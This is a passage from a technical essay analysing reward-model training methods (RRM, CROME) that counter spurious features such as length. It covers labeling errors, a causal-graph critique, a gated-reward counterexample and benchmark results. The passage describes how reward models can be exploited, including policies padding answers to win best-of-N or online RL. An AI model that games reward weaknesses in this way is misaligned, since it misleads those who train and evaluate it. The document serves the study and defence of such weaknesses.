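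CROME adds rewritten pairs to RRM's ties. When Gemini makes a response clearer, it may also make it longer. The clearer version is preferred under the original prompt, which then rewards length as well as clarity. Labeling the two versions a tie under an unrelated prompt is meant to cancel the reward for length.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried to make ties without changing the prompt. They either paraphrased a response and labeled the paraphrase as equally good, or rewrote the rejected response to match the chosen one's content while keeping its original style. These labels are right only if the rewrite has exactly the intended content, and they found that language models do not manage this reliably. Moving two finished responses to another prompt avoids the problem because it leaves their text unchanged.

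Before filtering, CROME has about ten rewrites and one tie for every original pair, while RRM has six ties. CROME has no mismatched pairs, since its rewrites take their place. CROME then applies the same filter as RRM, with the same threshold of 0.2, and adds a check of text quality. It ends up with about 3.5 times as much data as it started with, close to RRM's 3.4 times.

### Borrowed responses that fit

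The rule is that a prompt's own response beats a borrowed one. This is easy to defend when the prompt's own response is the chosen one, but in half of the mismatched pairs it is the rejected one. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected response is still acceptable, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. But the label is correct as long as the rejected response is better than the borrowed one. The terse recipe, for example, only has to be more useful than tax advice to someone making soup. Even a solution with an arithmetic error is arguably a better reply to a math problem than a correct solution to some other problem.

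The label is wrong when the borrowed response suits the prompt, which is clearest with short answers. Suppose the prompt is "Is 91 divisible by 7?", the chosen response is "Yes" and the rejected response is "No". If a partner in the group contributes another "Yes", the rules produce a mismatched pair in which "No" beats "Yes". The original pair has the same prompt and responses but the opposite label, so the best a model can do with one label each way is score the two answers equally.

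The rules also label the chosen "Yes" as better than the borrowed "Yes". This makes no sense, but it is harmless in a Bradley-Terry model because identical texts under the same prompt always get identical scores, so the comparison can't change the model. Such a label is only a problem when two equally good replies differ slightly, because it then trains the model to prefer one of them for trivial differences.

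Many replies in conversations suit more than one prompt, such as "You're welcome!" or a request for more detail. Refusals are the most important example. Suppose the lock-picking prompt is paired with one that asks how to copy a stolen credit card, where the chosen response is "I can't help with that." That refusal is also a good answer to the lock-picking prompt, but the rules label the lock-picking instructions as better because they are the prompt's own response and the refusal is borrowed.

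Such accidents should be rare in a broad dataset. PKU-SafeRLHF is the only safety dataset among the sources Liu and colleagues list for their training mixture. It contributed 26,874 of roughly 796,000 pairs, before the mixture's curators removed some. Even if every prompt in it were a harmful request, both the prompt and the borrowed response would come from it in only about one mismatched pair in 900.

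Shuffling should match two examples with exactly the same prompt even less often. Preference datasets commonly contain several pairs for one prompt, and the rules treat responses from a different pair as borrowed even if the prompt is identical. But even if every prompt occurred in ten pairs, shuffling 700,000 pairs would match only about nine of them with another pair that has the same prompt.

A narrow dataset is riskier. Suppose a company trains a reward model on conversations with customers who mostly ask one of 20 equally common questions. Each partner then has a 5% chance of answering the same question as the prompt at hand. When one partner does, one of the mismatched pairs compares the prompt's own rejected response with that partner's chosen response. The rejected response is labeled the winner, although the borrowed one is probably better. Five of the six ties are also wrong, because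 the matching partner's two responses are no longer equally irrelevant, and each should beat both of the other partner's responses. A developer with such data should at least choose partners from different categories of question.

### Unsafe responses as winners

The label can be wrong even when the borrowed response doesn't suit the prompt. When the lock-picking prompt comes first in its group, the lock-picking instructions are one of its own responses, so in mismatched pairs they are labeled better than both recipes and both tax answers. Most developers would much rather have their assistant send a soup recipe than the instructions, even though the recipe doesn't answer the prompt.

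The ties cause a related problem. Under the soup prompt, the refusal and the lock-picking instructions count as equally good. Neither helps with the soup, but only the refusal is harmless. Each response wins four of its 14 new comparisons, loses four and ties six. For the instructions, none of these results depends on their being dangerous. Only the original pair, in which the refusal wins, teaches the model anything about the danger.

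Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the method sometimes uses a rejected response as the new winner and that it gives two borrowed responses an even chance of winning. This may cause unwanted behavior if the new winner is unsafe or if only one of the two borrowed responses is safe.

PKU-SafeRLHF could cause the first problem in up to about 107,000 of the 5.6 million mismatched pairs before filtering, or just under 2%, because each of its rejected responses is labeled the winner in four mismatched pairs. The true figure for this source is lower because some of these responses will be harmless, but other sources may contain unsafe responses too. Either way, this error is much more common than a borrowed refusal that happens to fit, because it needs only one safety example in the group, not two.

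The filter probably increases the share of wrong labels. It keeps the comparisons in which the ordinary model disagrees with the label, which can happen because either the model or the label is wrong. An ordinary model that has learned something about safety may well prefer the refusal to the lock-picking instructions under the soup prompt, in which case the filter keeps the incorrect tie label. Meanwhile, it discards the comparisons in which the model agrees with a correct label. If 1% of the labels are wrong and all of these survive, but only 20% of the correct ones do, almost 5% of the surviving labels are wrong.

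Where a dataset included quality scores, the original mixture excludes pairs whose two responses had similar scores, because labels are less reliable for close calls. RRM's filter has no such safeguard. The filter is a sensible way to find informative examples when the labels are reliable, but here a rule assigned the labels and nobody checked them. Later experiments give conflicting results on how much RRM harms or helps accuracy on safety prompts.

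The tie label doesn't record anyone's judgment. A person who had to choose between an accurate and an inaccurate tax answer to a question about soup might reasonably prefer the accurate one. CROME makes many ties of this kind on purpose, because accuracy is one of the qualities that Gemini raises or lowers in its rewrites. Labeling the two answers as equal means deciding that accuracy shouldn't matter when a response is off topic. That decision may be useful for training, but it is hard to call it true or false.

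### Repairing the labels

One of two remedies that Liu and colleagues suggest for future work is to score the winner of each new comparison with a separate safety model and discard the comparison if the score is low. This would remove the four comparisons that the lock-picking instructions win but keep the four they lose to other prompts' own responses. The training data would then penalize unsafe text under any prompt, which is what a developer should want.

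But a tie has no winner, so this remedy leaves the tie between the refusal and the instructions in place. A developer would also have to compare the safety scores of tied responses. If the scores are far apart, the developer can either drop the tie or change it to a preference for the safer response.

Liu and colleagues also suggest using feedback from a language model, as in Constitutional AI, where a model judges responses by a written list of principles. The model would check that the winners are of high quality and that the labels follow rules that hold for every prompt, such as rules about safety, style and factuality. This could handle ties as well as mismatched pairs. Including style is awkward because a preference for one style under every prompt is very close to the artifacts that training on borrowed responses should remove. A developer also has to list in advance the preferences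 that should hold for every prompt, and much of the appeal of training on borrowed responses was that it did not require such a list.

The four mismatched pairs in which a rejected response wins are needed to keep winners and losers balanced. Without them, each chosen response would still win four mismatched pairs but lose only two, while each rejected response would lose two and win none. Any feature that is more common among chosen responses, such as length, would again predict the winner.

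A better option is to keep only the mismatched pairs in which both responses are chosen ones, such as the full recipe against the full tax answer. Each chosen response then wins two and loses two, which keeps the balance, and no rejected response ever wins. This discards six of the eight mismatched pairs in each group, which seems acceptable given that Liu and colleagues left half of their new comparisons unscored and discarded most of the rest. A chosen response can still be unsafe if both responses in the original pair were, so this would reduce the problem but not remove it. The ties would need separate treatment.

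None of these changes would detect a borrowed response that happens to suit the prompt. That requires a person or a model to read the two together. *RoboReward* (2026) uses a similar check in robotics, where it trains reward models to score how well a robot in a video carried out an instruction. Recordings of failures are scarce, so the training set includes artificial ones, some made by changing the instruction that goes with a video. A second model that can interpret video then checks each artificial example. It keeps an example only if the new instruction makes sense for the video and the score fits the written criteria, and it discards ambiguous cases. *RoboReward* acknowledges that the resulting labels are still imperfect, but the training data also includes real successes and failures that people have scored.

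The equivalent for text would be to ask a language model whether the borrowed response is a reasonable reply to the prompt, and to drop the comparison if the answer is yes or unclear. It would make sense to do this after the filter. For RRM, that would mean checking 1.7 million comparisons instead of 9.8 million, and wrong labels are most concentrated in those 1.7 million. CROME also checks quality after the filter, but the example Srivastava and colleagues give is a fluency score. A borrowed refusal that suits the prompt is fluent, so that score would not catch it.

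The question for the checking model needs careful wording, because safe refusals can look off topic, as Lu and colleagues found. A model that checked only for a topic match could classify "I can't help with that" as unrelated to picking a lock, and then approve the label that ranks lock-picking instructions above the refusal.

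## What do the pairs teach, and what do they leave untouched?

A reward model only has to fit the comparisons it trains on, and there may be several ways to do that even if every label on the borrowed responses is right. Liu and colleagues' proof that their comparisons rule out artifacts doesn't hold in general. Mismatched pairs do make it pointless to score responses without regard to the prompt, but a model can fit every mismatched pair and every tie and still prefer the longer of two on-topic answers.

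### The causal graph behind RRM

Liu and colleagues describe where a preference label comes from with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. These are its variables:

| Variable | Meaning | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ | The prompt | – |
| $Y_1$, $Y_2$ | The two responses | – |
| $S$ | Contextual signal: how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt than the other | Prompt and responses |
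| $A$ | Artifact, such as a difference in length | Responses only |
| $C$ | Label: 1 if $Y_1$ wins, 0 if $Y_2$ wins | $S$, and perhaps $A$ |

They assume that $S$ and $A$ together carry everything that affects the label, and ask whether an arrow runs from $A$ to $C$. If it does, length itself helps a response win comparisons. If it doesn't, longer responses may still win more often, but only because better answers tend to be longer.

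They use d-separation, a rule for reading independence off a graph, to work out what each version of the graph predicts. Information normally flows along any path between two variables, whichever way its arrows point, and fixing the value of a variable in the middle blocks it. We can infer something about the content of two responses from their lengths, how well they fit the prompt from their content, and which one probably won from the fit. Once we know the fit, length gives us no further information about the winner along this path.

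By contrast, a collider, a variable that two arrows point into, blocks a path by default, and fixing its value opens the path. $S$ is a collider because the prompt and the responses both have arrows into it. If we know that a soup recipe won by a wide margin on fit, we can guess that the prompt was about soup.

Two variables are d-separated if the values we fix block every path between them. They are then independent in any distribution the graph can represent. Liu and colleagues also assume the converse, known as faithfulness, which means that the graph implies every independence in the data.

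If there is no arrow from $A$ to $C$, we should find that the artifact gives no further information about the label once we know the full text of both responses ($A \perp C \mid (Y_1, Y_2)$) or once we know the contextual signal ($A \perp C \mid S$). The second prediction means that among comparisons where one response fits its prompt better by the same amount, having the artifact doesn't help a response win.

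Proposition 3.1 in the paper states that ordinary preference data can't always reveal whether the arrow exists. The proof supposes that the first response wins with probability $\sigma(\beta S + \alpha)$, so that the artifact has no influence, and that the artifact happens to be an exact linear function of the signal, $A = kS + m$. Then

$$\beta S + \alpha = (\beta - k)S + A + (\alpha - m).$$

The right-hand side gives the artifact a weight of 1 but predicts the same probabilities as the left-hand side. For instance, if $A$ always equals $2S$, then $3S$ and $S + A$ are equal, so no amount of such data can show which formula produced the labels.

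Borrowed responses break this link. A long recipe is still long under the tax prompt, but it no longer fits, so length no longer indicates fit. Liu and colleagues derive their new comparisons from the two independence relations. For independence given the responses, they keep two responses and change the prompt, which can change the label. For independence given $S$, they keep the label by letting the prompt's own response win, and they change the borrowed response that loses to it, which changes the artifacts.

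According to Proposition 3.2, if a reward model trains on the original pairs and the new comparisons, the graph has no arrow from $A$ to $C$. The one-sentence proof is by contradiction. If there were an arrow, the two independence relations would fail, which contradicts the new comparisons. The new labels do satisfy both relations, because the labeling rules depend only on where a response came from, not on its length or format. But it doesn't immediately follow that a model trained on these labels ignores artifacts.

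### What mismatched pairs rule out

Before filtering, every response is preferred in four mismatched pairs and rejected in four. Liu and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from their shuffling scheme alone.

Let $f(y)$ be a response-only score in a Bradley-Terry model, and let $d_i$ be the winner's score minus the loser's in mismatched pair $i$. If we add up these leads over all $n$ pairs, each response's score enters four times with a plus sign and four times with a minus sign. The total is therefore zero, whatever $f$ is. The loss on one pair, $\log(1 + e^{-d_i})$, is a convex function, which means that its average is never lower than its value at the average lead:

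$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log(1 + e^{-d_i}) \;\ge\; \log(1 + e^{0}) = \log 2.$$

The two sides are equal only if every lead is zero. A response-only score therefore has its lowest loss on the mismatched pairs when it gives competing responses the same score, and that loss is 0.69 per pair, no better than chance. This was clear from the arithmetic for one recipe and one tax answer, and the general argument extends it to a whole dataset.

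RRM is a pairwise model, though, and the proof doesn't cover it. Such a model can prefer the recipe to the tax answer, the tax answer to the refusal and the refusal to the recipe. With 700,000 examples, two examples are almost never in each other's groups, so a recipe and a tax answer paired under the soup prompt will hardly ever be paired again under the tax prompt. A lookup table of response pairs could therefore fit nearly all the mismatched pairs without using the prompts.

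Such a table would not help on new data, since a fresh shuffle is equally likely to put the two responses under either prompt. Liu and colleagues also trained for only one epoch, so the model saw each comparison once and had little to gain from memorizing it. The mismatched ties also make the table fit worse, because each original pair appears twice more as a tie, under two other prompts. A table that ignores the prompt has to give the same probability all three times. The average loss is lowest, at 0.64, when the table gives the chosen response a probability of two-thirds. A model that uses the prompt could get the loss down to 0.46. So the conclusion probably carries over to RRM, but as a statement about what a model can learn from one pass through the data, not as a theorem about the lowest possible loss.

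### Diluting an artifact

Real reward models are neither blind to the prompt nor free of artifacts, so it helps to follow a single artifact through the data. Suppose bold type appears in 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones, independently from one response to the next. These numbers are invented, but the mixing follows RRM's scheme. For every 100 original pairs there are 800 mismatched pairs before filtering:

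| Comparisons | Number | Only the winner has bold type | Only the loser has bold type | Share won by the bold response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 100 | 36 | 16 | 69% |
| Mismatched pairs | 800 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Together | 900 | 236 | 216 | 52% |

The last column covers only comparisons in which exactly one response has bold type. Across the mismatched pairs, the winners are the same set of texts as the losers, so bold type is equally common in both groups.

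If a Bradley-Terry score depends only on bold type, the best-fitting bonus for a bold response over a plain one is the logarithm of the ratio between the two middle columns. This bonus is $\log(36/16) = 0.81$ on the original pairs and $\log(236/216) = 0.09$ on all nine comparisons together, so adding the mismatched pairs removes almost nine-tenths of it.

The filter changes these figures and can make the correlation negative. Scoring only a random half of the new comparisons leaves 100 mismatched pairs where only the winner has bold type and 100 where only the loser does. If the ordinary reward model gives higher scores to bold type, the errors that the filter keeps will more often be pairs in which the borrowed response is the bold one. Suppose the filter keeps 20 of the 100 pairs with a bold winner and 50 of the 100 with a bold loser. Together with the original pairs, this makes 56 comparisons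 that the bold response wins and 66 that it loses, so it wins only 46% of the time. The original pairs contain 20 more bold winners than bold losers, so the correlation turns negative when the mismatched pairs that remain contain over 20 more bold losers than bold winners.

Something like this would explain why the chosen responses in RRM's final training data are shorter on average than the rejected ones. Liu and colleagues present that data as better calibrated, and the lengths are more evenly matched than before. But the coin-toss result holds only if every response wins as often as it loses, which is no longer true after filtering. A response-only score can now do better than chance by favoring short responses or, more generally, whatever the ordinary model undervalued. The filter therefore creates new biases if it overcorrects the ordinary model's.

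Dilution also has a limit that filtering doesn't affect. The 36 bold winners and 16 bold losers are still in the training data. The mismatched pairs outweigh them only if the model gives bold type the same bonus everywhere, and a model that can tell whether a response is on topic can vary that bonus.

### An artifact that counts only on topic

Imagine a reward model that gives zero to any off-topic response. An on-topic response gets 5 points plus a score for its length. We can call this a gated reward, because relevance acts as a gate that lets the length score through or shuts it out:

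$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 5 + a(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is on topic for } x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Compare it with an additive reward that gives the same 5 points for relevance but always adds the length score. Take two tax answers with identical content, one padded to earn 3 points for length and one concise enough to earn only 1:

| Reward | Padded answer, tax prompt | Concise answer, tax prompt | Padded answer, soup prompt | Concise answer, soup prompt |
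|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gated | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards rank the mismatched pairs correctly, since even a terse recipe scores 6 under the soup prompt if it earns 1 point for length. They differ on the tie between the two tax answers under the soup prompt. The additive reward puts the padded answer 2 points ahead, so its loss is 1.13 instead of the minimum of 0.69. The gated reward scores both answers equally and reaches the minimum.

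The gated reward puts the right response ahead in all eight mismatched pairs in a group and fits all six ties exactly. If the 5 points leave too much loss on the mismatched pairs, a larger constant will bring that loss as close to zero as we like. Yet under the tax prompt, the reward still gives the padded answer an 88% chance of beating an equally good concise one. In best-of-N, every candidate is an attempt at the same prompt, so the gate is always open and this reward model would keep picking padded answers.

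This counterexample, which isn't in Liu and colleagues' paper, contradicts their Proposition 3.2 as stated, at least if the proposition is about what a trained model does. The artifact influences which response the model prefers, but that influence disappears whenever a response is off topic, so no new comparison reveals it. The proof concludes that the independence relations hold for every comparison, but it checks them only on comparisons that contain at least one borrowed response, not on the original pairs.

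A model with a perfect estimate of $S$ would have no use for artifacts even on the original pairs. But relevance alone is a poor substitute for $S$ when both responses are on topic. Lu and colleagues found that their measure of how well a response fits its prompt correctly distinguished chosen from rejected responses only about half the time. A model that has learned to recognize borrowed responses therefore still has to learn nearly everything it needs to rank the original pairs, and artifacts remain useful for that.

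Independence given the responses is also a weaker test than it seems. If $A$ is the difference in length, the two responses determine it completely. With the responses fixed, $A$ can't vary, so it is independent of the label whether or not the arrow exists. The step "if there were an arrow, this relation would fail" is therefore wrong for length, bold type or any other feature that can be computed from the text. Faithfulness excludes such cases by assumption. In their proof of Proposition 3.1, Liu and colleagues add random noise to the artifact. That noise would make the relation informative, but the length of a given text has no noise.

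Independence given $S$ is a more substantial assumption, and on one reading it rules out the gated reward. $S$ is a single number that measures how much better one response fits than the other. Two equally good tax answers have an $S$ of zero under the tax prompt, and two equally useless ones have an $S$ of about zero under the soup prompt. If the label can depend only on $S$ and $A$, as the paper assumes, length can't matter in one case without mattering in the other. It would then follow from the ties that length matters in neither. But a language model isn't restricted in this way. It processes the whole text and can easily distinguish two good answers from two irrelevant ones, even if the difference in fit is zero both times.

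The gated reward also affects how we should interpret tests with swapped prompts. When Mao and colleagues put random prompts in front of pairs of responses, the reward gaps of QRM-Llama3-8B stayed centered on their original values. A gated reward would shrink those gaps to zero and appear to fix the problem completely, even though it would still favor padding whenever the responses answered the prompt. The RMGAP benchmark is harder for a gated reward to pass, because all four responses in a set are on topic for all of its prompts. The gated reward would always pick the longest response and be right for one user in four.

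### What the ties add

If the reward is additive, the ties do what Liu and colleagues intend. Neither response in a tie earns the relevance bonus, so any difference between their scores comes from their artifact scores. The model can fit the ties exactly only if that difference is always zero. Since the length bonus is the same under every prompt, fitting the ties exactly removes it everywhere.

Mismatched pairs are much less effective against an additive reward, because the loss on a pair flattens out once the model is confident. When a prompt's own response leads by 5 points for relevance, the model gives it a 99% chance of winning, and half a point more or less for bold type barely changes that. Training on the mismatched pairs therefore has little effect on the bonus for bold type, and the original pairs determine its size.

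The bold-type example shows how large this effect is. The table gives the lead that a bold response gets over a plain one on topic, if training minimizes the loss completely and the model can use only bold type and relevance. These are again calculations from invented frequencies, without the filter:

| Training data | Reward that ignores the prompt | Additive reward with a very large relevance bonus | Gated reward |
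|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Original and mismatched pairs | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Original pairs, mismatched pairs and ties | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

With a relevance bonus of 5 points, the additive reward's lead after adding the mismatched pairs would be about 0.65, and it would approach 0.81 as the bonus grows. The better a model recognizes borrowed responses, the less the mismatched pairs remove artifacts from the rest of its score. The ties remain effective however good the model gets at this, but they don't reduce the lead to zero because the original pairs still increase it.

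The filter can also weaken the ties. It keeps a tie only if the ordinary model gives one response at least a 70% chance of winning. A lead of 0.81 gives the bold response a 69% chance, so in this example the filter would throw out every tie that could correct the bias. In practice, several artifacts often occur together, and their combined lead will be large enough in many ties. But a single mild bias could survive because it isn't enough to reach the threshold by itself.

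A deeper difficulty is that the ties can't distinguish good qualities, such as clarity, from artifacts, such as padding. Clear writing is valuable in a tax answer if the user asked about taxes, but useless if the user asked about soup. An ideal reward model would therefore also have a gate, rewarding clarity only when the response addresses the prompt. If the network learns a gated reward, the bonuses for clarity and padding both survive. If it learns an additive reward, the ties shrink both bonuses equally. In the graph, clarity counts as an artifact if it depends only on the response, even if readers value it.

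To separate clarity from padding, a model needs comparisons between on-topic responses that differ in one but not the other. Neither the mismatched pairs nor the ties include such comparisons. In a related criticism, Srivastava and colleagues say the mismatched pairs contrast relevance, which gives the model a basic idea of what is on topic but doesn't help it distinguish relevant answers that differ subtly in a single quality. CROME gets those finer distinctions from its rewrites.

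### Would training produce a gated reward?

In their bullet-point example, Srivastava and colleagues come close to describing a gated reward as the goal. They write that the ties should teach the model to reward bullet points "only if the content of the answer is relevant to the query." That accurately describes what a tie under an unrelated prompt can show, but a model could fit the description and still reward bullet points in every on-topic answer.

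In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues set a stricter goal. They want the learned reward to be independent of artifacts once the qualities that matter are held fixed. Their causal graph is more realistic than RRM's in one respect, because it allows artifacts to correlate with both the prompt and real quality. But a gated reward fails their criterion too, because it would still give different scores to two tax answers equal in accuracy, completeness and clarity if one had more bullet points.

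Their theory doesn't close the gap. It describes attributes of a response as variables that are either +1 or −1 and lets the reward contain products of two attributes. This includes gated rewards. If $R$ stands for relevance and $B$ for bullet points, a gated bonus of size $b$ is

$$b \cdot \frac{1 + R}{2} \cdot B = \frac{b}{2}B + \frac{b}{2}RB,$$

which equals $bB$ when the response is relevant and zero when it isn't. Srivastava and colleagues prove that a suitable method recovers the true reward, which has no artifact terms, with an error that grows only slowly with the number of artifacts. However, the theorem is about the rewrites and not about the ties. It also assumes that changing a real quality leaves all artifacts unchanged, while the reason for adding the ties was that actual rewrites often change both.

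With perfect rewrites, bullet points are the same in both versions, so the term in $B$ cancels and the data contains no information about its coefficient. The method sets that coefficient to zero because it selects the smallest coefficients that fit. A network that also trains on the original pairs, where bullet points may predict the label, could learn a different value.

The best defense of RRM is that a network which could learn a gated reward may not do so in practice. A fixed bonus for bold type is a simpler function than a bonus that switches on and off with relevance. If the network starts with a fixed bonus and ties then penalize it, reducing the bonus everywhere may be the easiest correction. The gated reward also lowers the loss only slightly. In the bold-type example, the average loss on the original pairs is 0.654 with the gated reward and 0.683 with the additive one. Averaged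 over all 15 comparisons in a group, the difference is only about 0.002 per comparison, so the network might not learn the gated reward in a single epoch.

This defense depends on how neural networks learn, so a causal graph can't establish it, and the incentive to learn a gate grows when many artifacts point the same way. A language model can also easily tell a soup recipe from tax advice, so a gate is easier to learn than the formula suggests. Some evidence does support RRM. When Liu and colleagues planted an artifact in the training data, RRM rewarded it less than the ordinary reward model did, even among responses written for the same prompt. A fully gated reward would not have shown that reduction.

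## What happened when reward models were trained on them?

At least three research groups have trained reward models with RRM's method and compared them with ordinary ones. RRM improved accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading chat responses in all ten comparisons. On safety and reasoning prompts, it improved accuracy in some comparisons and reduced it in others. Most of the evidence that RRM leads to better policies comes from a single group.

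### The original comparison

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024, on models that newer ones have since replaced. They trained Gemma-2-9b-it twice as a pairwise ranking model, with the same settings and one pass through the data each time. They trained the ordinary model on 700,000 preference pairs from RLHFlow, an open project that had combined eight public datasets. They trained RRM on the same pairs plus the 1.7 million comparisons with borrowed responses that had passed the filter.

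They then measured how often each model chose the right response on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories:

| Category | Pairs | Ordinary model (%) | RRM (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 97.77 | 96.51 | −1.26 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 51.54 | 65.57 | +14.03 |
| Safety | 740 | 78.54 | 83.90 | +5.36 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 94.58 | 90.62 | −3.96 |
| Average of the categories | 2,985 | 80.61 | 84.15 | +3.54 |

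Almost all of the gain in the average comes from Chat Hard, because the gain in Safety roughly cancels the losses in Chat and Reasoning. The average gives Reasoning a quarter of the weight, although Reasoning has almost half of the pairs. If we weight the categories by number of pairs, RRM's lead shrinks from 3.5 points to about 1.4.

Liu and colleagues suggest that accuracy on Reasoning fell because artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. That would explain why RRM didn't help, but not why it lowered accuracy. They give a better explanation when discussing a smaller model, where they say that some of what makes reasoning good doesn't depend on the prompt. An arithmetic error, for example, is an error whatever the question. But when RRM moves a correct and an incorrect solution to an unrelated prompt, it labels them a tie, which trains the model to overlook the error. About a fifth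 of the original pairs came from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems, so the training data probably contained many such ties.

The smaller model was Gemma-2-2b-it, with 2 billion parameters. RRM raised its average only from 71.01% to 72.25%. Chat Hard rose from 42.54% to 49.01%, Safety stayed at 72.7%, and Reasoning fell from 72.30% to 70.08%. The gain in Chat Hard and the loss in Reasoning almost exactly cancel out when each is weighted by its number of pairs.

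### Why Chat Hard improved

Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a benchmark that tests whether a judge can tell which of two responses follows an instruction. In roughly half of the category's pairs, the wrong response answers a similar but different instruction, and it often reads better than the right one. For example, a prompt might ask for a lentil soup recipe, with a plain recipe as the right response and an elegant guide to storing the soup as the wrong one.

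These test items closely resemble mismatched pairs, because in both, one response was written for the prompt and the other for something else. RRM's borrowed responses come from random prompts, though, so they are usually much further off topic. The gain therefore suggests that training on easy mismatches helps with harder ones, which is useful but narrower than removing artifacts in general.

A reward model could improve on these items either by no longer favoring polished writing or by getting better at detecting when a response does something other than what the user asked. A model that neither favored polish nor detected relevance would score about 50%. The ordinary 2B model scored 42.54%, which is too far below 50% to be chance on 456 pairs, so it must have favored some feature of the wrong responses. RRM raised its score to 49.01%, which we would expect if training had only removed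 that preference. The 9B model reached 65.57%, which requires some ability to recognize the better response.

Neither result shows how artifacts affect RRM's scores when both responses do what the user asked. A gated reward, which counts length and polish only when a response is relevant, would give the storage guide a low score but still score a padded recipe above a concise one. Liu and colleagues report only a total score for Chat Hard. Separate scores for its different kinds of item would help show the effect, because in some of them both responses attempt the same task.

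### Better policies, or shorter answers?

Liu and colleagues also tested the reward models by using them to guide a policy, Gemma-2-9b-it. They ran best-of-N selection with 8 and 64 candidates, and they trained Gemma with DPO on response pairs selected using each reward model.

The main evaluation was AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each response with one from GPT-4 and the score is the percentage of wins. Such judges tend to prefer longer responses, so the benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate how the policy would have done without the advantage of length.

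For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model with ODIN, an earlier method that targets length alone. ODIN splits the reward into a quality score and a length score, and trains the quality score to be uncorrelated with length.

| Reward model | Use | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Plain win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best-of-8 | 36.87 | 50.14 | 3,072 |
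| RRM | Best-of-8 | 47.68 | 53.19 | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | Best-of-64 | 40.52 | 57.62 | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best-of-64 | 62.82 | 63.03 | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 |

RRM's advantage over the ordinary model is 11 to 22 points on the length-controlled win rate but only 2 to 5 points on the plain win rate, which favors long responses. Much of the larger gain therefore comes from getting similar results with far less text. The responses that RRM chose in best-of-N were about 40% shorter, yet they still won slightly more often on the plain measure.

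The step from 8 to 64 candidates is the most encouraging part of the table. Having more candidates is a harder test of the reward model, since they are more likely to include an unusual response that it mistakenly scores too highly. The length-controlled win rate rose by 15 points with RRM, compared with less than 4 with the ordinary model. The average length of the responses RRM chose stayed exactly the same. If RRM strongly preferred long or short responses, we would expect that average to change with more candidates to choose from.

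These numbers are also evidence against a fully gated reward, which would have kept choosing the long responses. It's less clear that RRM is neutral about length, since Liu and colleagues don't report the candidates' average length. Its filtered training data may have given it a mild preference for shorter responses.

With DPO, ODIN, which deals only with length, raised the length-controlled win rate by 15 points, more than three-quarters of RRM's 19-point gain. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades two-turn conversations out of 10, the ordinary model's policy scored 7.27, RRM's 8.31 and ODIN's 8.39. RRM had the better plain win rate, 43.31% against 37.13%, though its responses were also about 10% longer. RRM also had the advantage of the stronger pairwise format, while ODIN scores each response separately. RRM is meant to remove artifacts nobody has identified as well as length bias,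 but the extra benefit from that seems modest on these benchmarks.

The small reward models produced a surprise when Liu and colleagues used them to choose among responses from the same 9B policy:

| Reward model with 2 billion parameters | Use | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Plain win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best-of-8 | 44.21 | 45.83 | 2,264 |
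| RRM | Best-of-8 | 54.37 | 47.19 | 1,749 |
| Ordinary | Best-of-64 | 47.32 | 52.23 | 2,316 |
| RRM | Best-of-64 | 60.42 | 56.50 | 1,870 |

With the small model, RRM helped about as much as it had with the large model and 8 candidates, even though the small model had gained little on RewardBench. The ordinary 2B model chose shorter responses than the ordinary 9B model and had a better length-controlled win rate, despite being almost 10 points less accurate on RewardBench. RewardBench accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how strongly a reward model will favor length in use.

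None of these tests trains a policy continuously against the reward model. Liu and colleagues chose DPO because it made the evaluation more stable, but a policy in online reinforcement learning may find weaknesses that early samples would not reveal. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this harder test to a different kind of robust reward model, using the common algorithm PPO, but Liu and colleagues did not apply it to RRM.

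### Training without the ties

In theory, the ties should matter a lot, because mismatched pairs alone do little to reduce a fixed bonus for length once a model can recognize borrowed responses. Liu and colleagues tested this by training another reward model without the ties. The resulting DPO policy had a length-controlled win rate of 51.73% on AlpacaEval, compared with 52.49% for full RRM, and its responses were one character shorter on average. On MT-Bench it scored 8.44 overall, compared with 8.31 for full RRM, which was 0.05 ahead on the first turn but 0.34 behind on the second. Liu and colleagues conclude that dropping the ties slightly hurt quality, but the results are mixed, and a difference of less than a point on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts could easily be chance.

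So the mismatched pairs were apparently enough to remove the preference for length. This may be because of the filter, which kept only the mismatched pairs that were hard for the ordinary model. They were probably often hard because the borrowed response was longer, so training on them penalizes length much more than training on a random sample of mismatched pairs. If this explanation is right, a developer who skipped the filter would need the ties more.

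Liu and colleagues tested the model trained without ties only through its DPO policy, so the effect of removing ties on RewardBench accuracy is unknown. They also didn't train a model on the ties alone, which would have shown whether the mismatched pairs are just as dispensable.

### Planted phrases and emojis

Length is a difficult artifact to study because longer responses are sometimes better, so Liu and colleagues planted artifacts unrelated to quality. In the first test, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a random 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, then trained both an ordinary model and RRM on the altered data.

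In the ordinary pairs, a response containing the planted phrase always wins. Mismatched pairs weaken this link. Of every 100 original pairs, 10 have the phrase only in the winner and none have it only in the loser. The 800 mismatched pairs that go with them, before filtering, add 38 of each kind, bringing the totals to 48 and 38. If the bonus for the phrase had to be the same under every prompt, the best-fitting value would fall from as large as training allows to $\log(48/38) = 0.23$ points.

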